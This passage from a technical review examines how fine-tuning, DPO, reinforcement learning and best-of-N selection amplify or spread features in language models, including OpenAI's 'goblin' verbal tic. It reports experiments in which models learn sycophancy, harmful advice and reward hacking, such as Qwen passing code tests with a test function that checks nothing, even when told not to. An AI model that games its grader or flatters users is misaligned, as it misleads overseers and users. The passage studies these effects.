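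The evidence on social biases is less consistent. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a model of half a billion parameters on professional biographies, then for five rounds on biographies it had written itself. They measured the gap between men and women in how accurately the model identified a person's profession. When the model wrote by continuing the openings of real biographies, an index of this gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4. When it wrote new biographies after seeing three examples, the index rose from 13.2 to 18.8 in two rounds, then fell back to 13.5. By then, the model's score on a broad multiple-choice test had also fallen, from 42% to 25%. The early rise supports amplification without selection, but the later fall may only reflect that the model had become worse at identifying professions for both men and women.

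### Copying a trait through several generations

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against automatic compounding. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The paper studies seven traits: a mystical tone, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, giving harmful advice, and pessimism about Nvidia stock.

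The researchers first trained a copy of an initial model on a small set of examples with one trait. This *seed model* then answered open-ended questions about work, health and daily life, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the initial model on its answers. They repeated the cycle, training each new copy on the previous model's answers to more questions. Because every copy started from the same initial model, the trait could pass between cycles only through the text. Nobody selected the answers, so these runs tested copying without selection.

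GPT-4o-mini rated the trait from 1 to 100 in each model's answers to twelve questions. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplifying if its score was at least 15 points above the seed model's in any cycle from the fourth onward. They chose 15 points to stay above the noise in the scores. Because one high cycle is enough, the rule counts brief spikes, but it misses slow growth. If the score followed a feature's frequency, even the 60:40 feature under selection would fail after six rounds, because it rose only from 5% to 14%.

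In most runs, the effect did not grow. Superstitious optimism grew in a version with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it almost vanished by the sixth cycle. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the mystical tone stayed roughly level, and in some runs it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing. This fits the calculation for imperfect learners, in which learners copy more faithfully when they get more data per cycle.

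The researchers also trained four models on free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate on a small scale pretraining on web text that other models wrote. Only 12 of these 270 runs amplified the trait: five for the mystical tone, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for harmful advice. In the clearest cases, each model learned from 30 documents. With 50 documents, the trait stayed level or faded.

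Growth also depended heavily on chance. Roe and colleagues took the settings in which answer-based training had amplified a trait and repeated them with new random seeds. When they reused the original seed model, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, only one of 170 repeats amplified the trait.

The second figure exaggerates how fragile the growth is. For hopelessness, two extra seed examples could turn a model that barely showed the trait into one that showed it strongly. As a result, many retrained seed models never acquired the trait, which left nothing to amplify. The repeats with the original seed model are a fairer test of what happens once a trait is present. The share of those repeats in which the trait grew ranged from none for superstitious optimism to two thirds for hopelessness in the standard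 setup.

As a trait grew stronger in these runs, the model usually became less coherent. The most superstitious model wrote mostly emojis associated with luck, and hopeless models repeated apologies. Sycophantic models stayed more fluent while endorsing dangerous plans in stock phrases, so a developer might take longer to notice them than the others.

Given these results, plain copying seems unlikely to strengthen a trait by accident, at least for traits like these in small datasets. The results are less relevant to cases where selection slightly favors a trait, because no one favored the trait when choosing the data here. Copying can also sometimes strengthen a trait. Roe and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-2 became more politically biased when trained repeatedly on its own political articles.

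### Repeating DPO

Traits grew reliably when Roe and colleagues used DPO. In each cycle, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Training continued from the latest model, which also became the new reference policy. In a 4-billion-parameter model, superstitious optimism and the mystical tone grew strongly across a wide range of settings, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and harmful advice hardly grew.

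The growth could start from a very small difference. In early cycles, the trait scores were close to the initial model's, yet later cycles kept pushing in the same direction until some runs reached an extreme. The formula for DPO on answers from two different models explains why. Let L be the rise in the trait's log-odds relative to the initial model. If the trait is independent of other differences between the models, and training reaches DPO's ideal policy, then

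new L = L + L/β.

At β = 0.1, this multiplies L by 11 in every cycle. The latest model's habits determine which answers are preferred, so any increase in the trait strengthens the signal for the next one.

Restarting each cycle from the initial model mostly stopped the growth. Under ideal DPO, the growth would have continued, because with a restart the formula becomes new L = L/β, which still multiplies L by 10 at β = 0.1. The growth probably stopped because training ended far short of the ideal policy. Each cycle made one pass through 40 to 160 pairs with a small learning rate, so it changed the model only slightly. Restarting discards these small changes instead of letting them add up across cycles.

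Further runs tested this explanation but didn't settle it. With 600 pairs and a constant rather than decaying learning rate, the trait in restarted models rose slightly but stopped rising after the second cycle. Much higher learning rates mostly produced incoherent models with little growth in the trait. Restarts are a promising safeguard for short DPO runs, but they may protect less when each run is long enough to approach its optimum.

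When the researchers kept training the same model on its own documents without restarting it, no trait grew clearly, so continued training alone was not enough to cause the growth. DPO differs because it pushes the model away from the rejected answers as well as toward the chosen ones. Traits also grew reliably when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back instead of the initial model.

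The labels in these DPO runs were much more consistent than real preferences because the newer model's answer always won, regardless of its content. Roe and colleagues intended this to represent, in simplified form, users who always prefer the latest model. Under a 60:40 preference, answers with the feature would lose 40% of the pairs in which only one answer had it, and the feature's reward gap would stay the same from cycle to cycle instead of growing with L. The experiment shows that repeated DPO can compound the effect of a consistent preference, but it does not measure how quickly the effect of a slight human preference would compound.

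Roe and colleagues tracked the *branching factor*, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same average entropy. In every run where superstitious optimism grew, the branching factor at first rose with it, so the models were expressing the trait in more varied ways. In three runs with small β and many pairs, the branching factor later fell sharply, along with coherence. The early rise fits the covariance formula, which allows entropy to increase while an uncommon feature spreads.

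## Why do rewarded features appear where they were never rewarded?

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes a feature more likely in answers to one kind of prompt can also make it more likely in answers to other kinds. In the best-known example, OpenAI unknowingly rewarded creature words such as "goblin" under one optional personality, and they also became more common in answers without that personality.

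### The goblin case

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to check those words too. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

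The creatures became much more common a few months later with GPT-5.4, especially among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That personality's system prompt told the model to be a playful, unapologetically nerdy mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response elsewhere in ChatGPT.

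The system prompt explains some of this, because a request for playful language makes many playful words more likely. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. It scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

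OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Its researchers then tracked how often the two words appeared during training, with and without that prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training.

Supervised fine-tuning was a second route. OpenAI reuses some of its models' outputs as fine-tuning examples, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were relevant. A model that imitates examples with these tics can pick them up without receiving the Nerdy reward.

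OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt that forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* reported the instruction from code that OpenAI had made public. The instruction suppresses the habit without changing the model's parameters, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

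### What the account leaves open

The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, so the size of the reward gap is unknown. Some of the higher scores may also have come from the playful style of outputs that mention goblins rather than from the word itself.

OpenAI also doesn't separate direct transfer from the reuse of outputs as fine-tuning data. If the parallel rise took place within a single reinforcement learning run, reuse cannot explain it, because the fine-tuning data were already fixed when the run began. In GPT-5.5, both could have contributed. OpenAI's account includes no estimate of how much each did, and no controlled test in which the same model was retrained without the Nerdy reward and its mentions of goblins were counted.

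The fall in goblin mentions after mid-March is not such a test, because retiring Nerdy removed the 2.5% of responses that contained two thirds of them. If Nerdy's users then saw goblins as often as everyone else did, mentions would fall by about 66% even if the model did not change.

The size of the transfer is also uncertain. A chart from OpenAI compares how often GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins under each of ChatGPT's personalities. The last column below divides each rise by the rise under Nerdy, with both measured on a logarithmic scale.

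| Personality | Change in goblin mentions | Multiplied by | Log rise relative to Nerdy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 | 100% |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 | 58% |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 | 35% |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 | 13% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell | Below 1 | Negative |

These rises are far from equal, although OpenAI found nearly equal ones during training. The chart compares two released models that differ in many ways besides the Nerdy reward, and people who choose different personalities may ask different things. Similarity of tone may still matter, because among the other personalities, mentions of goblins rose most in those whose names suggest a tone like Nerdy's and fell in the two most businesslike ones.

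There is little outside evidence. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post, put a few short questions to five GPT models, ten times each. Asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins, and the post treats such results as evidence against the idea that human feedback caused the habit. Ten answers are too few to support that, because a model that mentioned goblins in a tenth of its answers would still produce none in a sample of ten about 35% of the time. The habit was also to use creatures as metaphors, and these questions did not invite metaphors. The post also cites a plot from Arena, the model-comparison site, as evidence that the habit was real in Arena's traffic, where no instruction suppressed it.

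### How an update reaches other prompts

Suppose the model writes answer y′ to prompt x′ and the answer has advantage A. A policy-gradient step of size η changes the parameters by ηA∇log π(y′|x′). To see what this does to a different answer y to a different prompt x, multiply the change in the parameters by the gradient of that answer's log-probability:

change in log π(y|x) ≈ ηA · K, where K = ∇log π(y|x) · ∇log π(y′|x′).

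K is positive when the same changes to the parameters make both answers more likely. Tomihari describes K as the model's measure of how similar two samples are, and adds up the contributions from all the samples in an update. If every prompt had its own parameters, K would be zero between different prompts, and nothing could transfer from one to another.

A toy model shows how much of the increase might transfer to other personalities. Let the log-odds of a goblin in an answer be w + v, where all personalities share w and each has its own v. A small training step under Nerdy raises w and Nerdy's v equally, so the log-odds rise twice as much under Nerdy as elsewhere. When the odds under Nerdy have grown 40-fold, the odds under every other personality have grown by a factor of √40, or about 6.3. If training changed only w, the odds would grow by the same factor under every personality. For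 a rare word, the relative rise in frequency would then also be the same, which is close to what OpenAI saw during training.

The ideal policy would show no transfer. The exponential tilt applies to each prompt separately, so a reward that applies only under Nerdy leaves the best answers to all other prompts unchanged. Transfer is a side effect of how training searches for that policy, and the objective often doesn't correct it. The expected reward and the KL penalty are both averages over the training prompts, so if a run contains only Nerdy prompts, neither changes when goblins spread to ordinary conversations.

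Adding ordinary prompts to the run helps only a little if the feature is harmless there. Suppose the share of ordinary answers containing goblins rises from 0.1% to 0.164%, the same relative increase as under the Default personality. The KL divergence on those prompts is less than 0.0002 nats, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.00002 of reward.

### When other prompts push back

The ordinary prompts counteract the feature much more strongly if their rewards count against it. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) demonstrated this with a network of about 100,000 parameters that multiplied single digits. The network was small enough for the researchers to calculate the probability of every possible answer at every step. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the right answer and one specific wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared an accepted wrong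 answer while keeping the number of checker errors constant.

If a wrong answer is rewarded on only one of 64 problems, it gets no reward on the other 63. The average answer to those problems gets some reward, so the wrong answer has a negative advantage there. Each update that makes it less likely on those problems also tends to make it less likely on the one where it is rewarded. When the same wrong answer is rewarded on all 64 problems, no problem's updates make it less likely.

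Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong, averaged over the problems. Training lowered this to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When all the problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the average rose to 16.0%, but the ten runs varied widely and their median was 11%, below the starting value. At three times the learning rate, the shared wrong answer gained in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. GRPO with groups of eight gave a similar rise of 66 points.

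Li and colleagues then gave every problem its own copy of the network, starting from the same parameters. The number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer made any clear difference, which is direct evidence that the effect of the reward had spread between problems through shared parameters. A KL penalty on all the problems also weakened the effect. At β = 0.3, a wrong answer accepted on only one problem no longer declined relative to the right one, but overall accuracy was 82%, compared with 98% without the penalty.

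A good answer that mentions a goblin scores about as well as any other good answer on most prompts, so training does not discourage the mention. Harmless features of style may therefore spread more easily than mistakes, which lower the score. A reward for plain language could explain why goblins became rarer under Efficient and Professional, but OpenAI's account does not mention such a reward.

### Transfer in larger models

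*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports a controlled comparison, which the goblin case lacks. The researchers added a small amount of data that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction to an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run. They compared the result with a baseline model trained from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. When all the added conversations were about health, the model also did better than the baseline on tests of deception and reward hacking unrelated to health. In another version, the researchers left out health and science, and the model still improved on health conversations.

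Honesty is useful in any conversation, though, and the researchers rewarded it deliberately. A word with a slight reward advantage under one system prompt might not appear as widely under other prompts.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a case of transfer between system prompts. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose grader had a loophole. The model could define its own test function, and a function that tested nothing earned the same reward as a correct solution. During training, the system prompt always described the model as an expert Python programmer.

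| System prompt at test time | Answers exploiting the loophole |
|---|---|
| Expert programmer (used in training) | 49.8% |
| None | 41.8% |
| Helpful assistant | 54.7% |
| Instruction not to exploit the reward | 53.6% |

All four rates were zero before training. Every problem mentioned the test function, so the loophole was equally visible under each prompt. The transfer was nearly complete, but the strategy earned a large reward without solving anything, whereas a stylistic feature gives only a slight advantage.

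### Why some habits stay with one persona

Other habits hardly spread. Zhao and colleagues explain the difference with a "persona hierarchy". A tuned model has a default persona, the helpful assistant, which appears unless a system prompt asks for something else. They propose that this persona also influences the model's answers when a prompt assigns it another role. Training under a prompt that resembles the default would then change the persona that influences every context, while training under an unusual prompt would mostly change the role that prompt assigns.

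To test this, researchers fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviors and 15 system prompts. The behaviors were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, confirming users' wrong answers to arithmetic questions, and writing code that passes only the visible tests. For the goblin examples, they asked Qwen3-4B ordinary questions with an instruction to always mention a goblin, and kept only the answers that did. All 120 models learned by imitation, without any reward, so the results concern how far a learned habit spreads and do not show how much a small reward would amplify it.

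They measured two quantities for each model. *Narrowness* is how often the behavior appears under the training prompt minus its average frequency under other prompts, so a large value means the behavior is mostly confined to the training prompt. The second quantity, measured before fine-tuning, is the training prompt's distance from the default. To compute it, they ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt, averaged its middle-layer hidden states at the last input token, and took the cosine distance between this average and the average with no system prompt.

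The more distant the training prompt was from the default, the narrower the habit tended to be. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviors, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. (The paper's abstract reverses this result, saying that narrowness rises with *similarity* to the default.) When squared, these correlations suggest that distance accounts for about half of the variation in narrowness for Qwen and a third for Llama. Zhao and colleagues recommend using distance only to rank training prompts, because it does not predict how often a behavior will appear.

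How far the feature spread beyond its training prompt could vary greatly with the prompt. When Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under others. In a set of runs with three more distinctive prompts, the averages were 63.8% under the training prompt and 0.4% under others.

What a model learns under a unique prompt may also spread to other prompts. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B learned to give risky financial advice, always with a system prompt that stated a particular session number. It then gave misaligned answers to general questions 57.1% of the time with that number and 48.8% of the time under other prompts. When the training prompt instead gave the model the role of a homunculus, an artificial being from alchemy, the rates were 67.0% with that prompt and 27.7% under others.

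One of the 15 training prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When a model learned to mention goblins under this prompt, the narrowness was 61.9 percentage points, so goblins were almost absent under other prompts. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that goblins spread beyond Nerdy, but part of the conflict arises because OpenAI reported relative increases rather than percentage points. If a model mentioned goblins in 0.1% of answers before training, a rate of 0.4% afterward is a fourfold rise.

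### Where in the model the habit sits

Zhao and colleagues used *activation patching* to find out which parts of the input a habit depends on. While a fine-tuned model processed a prompt, they replaced its activations at chosen tokens in one layer with those of the original model. If the habit then appeared less often, the replaced activations had helped to produce it. They compared patching the tokens up to the user's message, which include the system prompt, with patching the markers that open the model's reply, which are the same under every system prompt.

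When goblins had not spread beyond their training prompt, patching the system prompt removed many of them and patching the reply markers did little. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, whose goblins had spread widely, the reverse was true. The reward-hacking models showed a weaker version of this pattern. In one that had learned to reward hack as a helpful assistant, patching the reply markers at a single middle layer lowered the rate from 72% to 46%. This fits the idea of a shared component, although a habit that appears under every prompt would be unlikely to depend on the text of any one prompt anyway.

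### How earlier training changes what spreads

Distance and narrowness might be correlated because both depend on something else, such as how unusual a prompt's wording is. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried to change the distance. In one experiment, they trained a model on one behavior with no system prompt, then on a second behavior under one of three other prompts. The first stage usually moved those prompts closer to the default, and the second behavior spread further than it otherwise would have. For instance, training on goblins first reduced the narrowness of sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

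The effect was largest when both stages taught the same behavior:

| Training on goblins | Under the second-stage prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only (no system prompt) | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of the 68.0% in the last row was already there after the first stage, but the second stage added more than 20 percentage points under prompts it never used. The same training on a fresh model left goblins in only 0.4% of answers under those prompts. OpenAI's models may have gone through something similar. Once fine-tuning examples had made goblins part of the default assistant's vocabulary, further rewards under Nerdy could have made them more common everywhere. OpenAI has not published the order of its training stages in enough detail to check this.

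In a more direct test, the researchers gave a model the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt and trained it to respond to 8,000 web texts as it would with no system prompt. This reduced the prompt's distance from the default by 94%. Behaviors that the model then learned under the prompt spread further beyond it, but by different amounts. Narrowness fell from 18.5 to −0.1 points for reward hacking and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Some of the change may come from extra training of any kind, because the narrowness of sycophancy also fell, to 16.9, when the researchers instead aligned two unrelated personas with each other, which hardly changed the distance.

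Teaching the default assistant to mention goblins cut their average narrowness from 63.5 to 4.8 points. Moving the persona almost all the way to the default had a much smaller effect. Whether an odd word spreads may depend less on how similar two personas are than on whether the model already uses the word without being asked.

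## Which methods amplify most in direct comparisons?

When researchers start several methods from the same model, reinforcement learning usually narrows the range of answers, or spreads a feature, more than best-of-N selection. With supervised fine-tuning, the direction of the effect depends on the data. These comparisons rarely control for how far each method moves the model. In the 60:40 example, most of the gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-N disappears at equal KL divergence.

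### Diversity and length under PPO

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT, PPO and best-of-16 on a 7-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts. PPO and best-of-16 used the same SFT model and reward model. For each of 500 posts, the researchers sampled 16 summaries and measured how much they differed in wording, meaning and logic. PPO's summaries of a post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. The logical measure, which counts contradictions and entailments between summaries, hardly differed between the two.

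The researchers also compared one summary from each post with the others. This test is more relevant to a habit such as a stock phrase, which makes answers to different prompts alike. PPO's summaries were slightly less varied than the SFT model's, while those from best-of-16 were at least as varied in wording and meaning. Since best-of-16 used the same reward model, the reward model alone cannot explain PPO's loss of variety. Early tests on general instructions showed no meaningful differences, perhaps because these measures work poorly on long answers.

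Singhal and colleagues tracked one feature, length, across their three datasets. "Longest of 8" in the table means they sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest.

| Average length in tokens | SFT | DPO | Longest of 8 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 164 | 141 | 230 |
| Technical questions | 203 | 248 | 249 | 257 |
| Synthetic dialogues | 59 | 68 | 117 | 94 |

PPO lengthened answers more than DPO did on all three datasets, though answers to the technical questions were already close to the length limit. On WebGPT, PPO's average answer was much longer than the longest of eight SFT answers.

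To estimate how much of PPO's reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared PPO with SFT inside each band. Gains within bands made up 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on the dialogues and 53% on the technical questions. The rest came from the shift to longer answers. The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from the two models fell into the same bands. In a run with β three times as large, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%. This method also counts any useful content that a longer answer adds as a gain from length.

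Two methods can favor the same feature but affect the rest of the answer differently. When Singhal and colleagues ran PPO on WebGPT with a reward based only on closeness to a target length, the answers averaged 118 tokens and beat the SFT model's answers in 56% of simulated judgments, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave a higher average length, 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%.

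In an experiment by Hahm and colleagues, the share of answers containing a word that merely accompanied better answers rose from 19% to nearly 100% under PPO and DPO, and to 60% under best-of-16.

### What later studies changed

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that training data also contribute to the loss of diversity, which early studies tended to attribute to a particular method. They studied the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, which has a public checkpoint for each training stage. The Think and Instruct versions both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The table gives changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

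| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38 | 34 |

Think lost most of its diversity in SFT, where it imitated reasoning examples written by only two other models. Instruct's SFT stage started from Think's SFT model, used examples from more sources, and recovered part of the lost diversity. DPO therefore had less diversity to remove in Think than in Instruct, which partly explains its small effect in Think. But even as a share of the diversity present when DPO began, it removed less in Think (11%) than in Instruct (37%).

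Think also writes out its reasoning before answering, which could have made its final answers more alike. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning to test this, accuracy fell on hard tasks, but diversity did not recover.

Other versions, called RL-Zero, skipped SFT and DPO and kept 93% of the base model's diversity. This is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning reduces diversity less than SFT and DPO do, because RL-Zero had hardly learned the task, which was story writing. A judge model preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% for Think and Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems close to what the reward covered, the reinforcement learning stage alone reduced Instruct's diversity by 37% of the base model's level.

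The choice of measure can reverse a result. In Think's stories, a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of whole outputs differently. Some of the lost variety comes from models making fewer mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on a set of programming problems.

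### When SFT makes answers too varied

SFT has a target that preference optimization lacks, namely the distribution of the examples it imitates. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure how far a model misses that target by its *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For a distribution p, this is C(p) = Σ p². If q is the fitted model and b is its average error over repeated fits, then

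average C(q) − C(p) = variance of q + Σ b² + 2 Σ p·b.

The variance and Σ b² cannot be negative, so they can only make answers more repetitive than the target. The last term can have either sign. Suppose people choose between two answers 80:20, which gives a collision probability of 0.68. A model that always learns 70:30 has a collision probability of 0.58, so its answers are too varied. If half the fitted models learn 70:30 and half learn 90:10, their errors average to zero, but their average collision probability is 0.70, which is slightly too repetitive.

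Skobelev and colleagues found errors in both directions when they trained small models on artificial languages with known probabilities. They then fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before this fine-tuning, three of the four models typically repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the survey respondents. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers and others less, and SFT moved both toward the human level.

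The collision probabilities of an SFT model and its target can differ by at most √KL(p ‖ q), which shrinks as the model learns the target better. If the divergence is 0.01 nats, they differ by at most 0.1. More preference data does not similarly reduce the exponential tilt, because it only improves the estimate of the same reward gap.

### GRPO and rejection fine-tuning

In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model writes several answers, a checker discards the wrong ones, and SFT trains the model on one that remains. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with GRPO on 1,500 GSM8K problems. Both methods started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and sampled eight answers per problem. Rejection fine-tuning trained on the shortest correct answer, while GRPO trained on both correct and incorrect answers, without a KL penalty.

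With each of three random seeds, GRPO lowered all three diversity measures and rejection fine-tuning raised them. On average, token entropy fell by 0.055 nats under GRPO and rose by 0.028 nats under rejection fine-tuning. The number of different final answers in 32 attempts at a problem fell by 1.30 under GRPO and rose by 0.56 under rejection fine-tuning, and the entropy of the final answers fell by 0.164 nats and rose by 0.091 nats. A version of rejection fine-tuning with a KL penalty gave similar results.

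Accuracy accounts for much of the difference in how varied the final answers are. It rose by about five percentage points under GRPO and fell by one or two under rejection fine-tuning. Each problem has only one correct final answer, so a model that is right more often gives fewer different answers. Among wrong answers alone, the share that were unique was almost the same for both methods (75.8% for GRPO and 76.9% for rejection fine-tuning).

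The wording of *correct* solutions is better evidence. Rath and colleagues measured what fraction of three-word sequences were unique among a problem's correct solutions. This fraction was 15% lower under GRPO, and 14% lower after they cut the solutions to the same length. These checks used two of the three seeds. Both methods still had a 91% chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)⁸, regardless of how varied the correct solutions are.

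The comparison cannot show which part of GRPO narrowed the answers, because the methods differ in their loss function and their use of wrong answers, and rejection fine-tuning also favors short answers. Whether GRPO narrows or broadens answers may also depend on the model. Rath and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which GRPO raised token entropy in two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had already learned to reason from other models' examples.

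### Matching methods on KL or reward

None of these comparisons holds everything but the method fixed:

| Study | Feature or diversity measure | Methods | Result | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Variety across prompts | SFT, PPO, best-of-16 | Slightly lower under PPO than SFT; no loss under best-of-16 | Strength of optimization |
| Singhal and colleagues | Length | DPO, PPO | Greater increase under PPO | Strength of optimization; accuracy of the learned reward |
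| Karouzos and colleagues | Variety of meaning | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | SFT cost Think most; DPO cost Instruct more than Think | Data; diversity left by earlier stages |
| Skobelev and colleagues | Repetition relative to people | Before and after SFT | Moved toward the human level from both sides | Amount of data |
| Rath and colleagues | Entropy, unique answers | GRPO, rejection fine-tuning | Fell under GRPO, rose under rejection fine-tuning | Accuracy; use of wrong answers |

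Strength of optimization matters most for comparisons with best-of-N, because N limits how far selection can move the distribution. As before, let U be an answer's reward quantile. Selection multiplies an answer's probability by N·U^(N−1), so the KL divergence is the average of ln N + (N − 1) ln U over the selected answers. The average of ln U for the best of N answers is −1/N, which gives

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

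This value, which ties can only lower, is about 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 8.0 nats for N = 8,192. Under the normal approximation, the KL-penalized optimum at β = 0.1 is about 50 nats from the reference policy, and best-of-N would need an N of about 10²² to move that far.

This difference in distance explains most of the gap between the two methods in the 60:40 example, where the feature appears in 9% of answers under best-of-16 and 75% at the optimum for β = 0.1. At β = 0.52, where the optimum has about the same KL as best-of-16, the feature appears in only 10% of answers. Matching the methods on reward instead of KL gives nearly the same result.

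Best-of-N limits amplification because it can return an answer with the feature only if at least one of the N samples has it. If the base rate is 5%, best-of-16 can raise it to at most 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, however much the reward favors the feature. For a word that appears in one answer in a thousand, the limit is 1.6%.

Two runs with the same β aren't necessarily comparable. When Singhal and colleagues tripled β, PPO's average output length fell from 230 tokens to 120 on WebGPT but hardly changed on the other two datasets. Kirk and colleagues found that a larger β lowered the variety of summaries of the same post. This contradicts the formula for the optimum, so those runs probably ended far from the optimum.

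Even when KL is measured, the result depends on whether the methods are matched on KL or on reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-N, using a separate "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. Reinforcement learning needed more KL than best-of-N, both to improve quality and later to over-optimize, so it looks gentler when the two are matched on KL. But when they had the same score from the reward model they were optimizing, their gold scores were similar.

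In theory, the exponential tilt gives the highest possible reward for its KL. A run that reaches the same reward with more KL has also changed the answers in ways that did not raise the reward, for example by settling on one of several equally good answers. Comparing methods at equal reward includes these changes in the measured effect, while comparing them at equal KL partly hides them.

Matching on true quality alone can also mislead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the win rates of DPO and related methods with the curve

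R = d(a − b ln d), where d = √KL,

and a and b are constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls, so two runs can have the same win rate at very different distances from the reference policy. A slightly rewarded feature will usually be more common in the run that moved further. The same paper found that smaller models, and models with smaller KL budgets, extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length. A tightly constrained DPO run could therefore seem more biased toward length than a loosely constrained PPO run just because of the constraint.

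More preference data also raises the true reward that optimization can reach. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a much larger model. They scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and applied best-of-N or an exponential tilt to the same answers. Under both methods, the highest achievable true reward grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

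Their theory assumes normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL of K can gain at most σ√(2K), and the comparisons impose a second limit that grows with √(ln M). Once K is much larger than ln M, further optimization mostly exploits the reward model's errors. At the same KL, a method with less preference data may therefore be over-optimizing while one with more data is still improving.

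Aouad and colleagues reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so their experiment leaves out training effects such as those of GRPO's sampling cycle. To measure those effects on a small feature, researchers would need to run each method at several strengths with the same reward model and plot the feature's frequency against both KL and reward, which none of the studies in the table does.

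### Training length and the mix of problems

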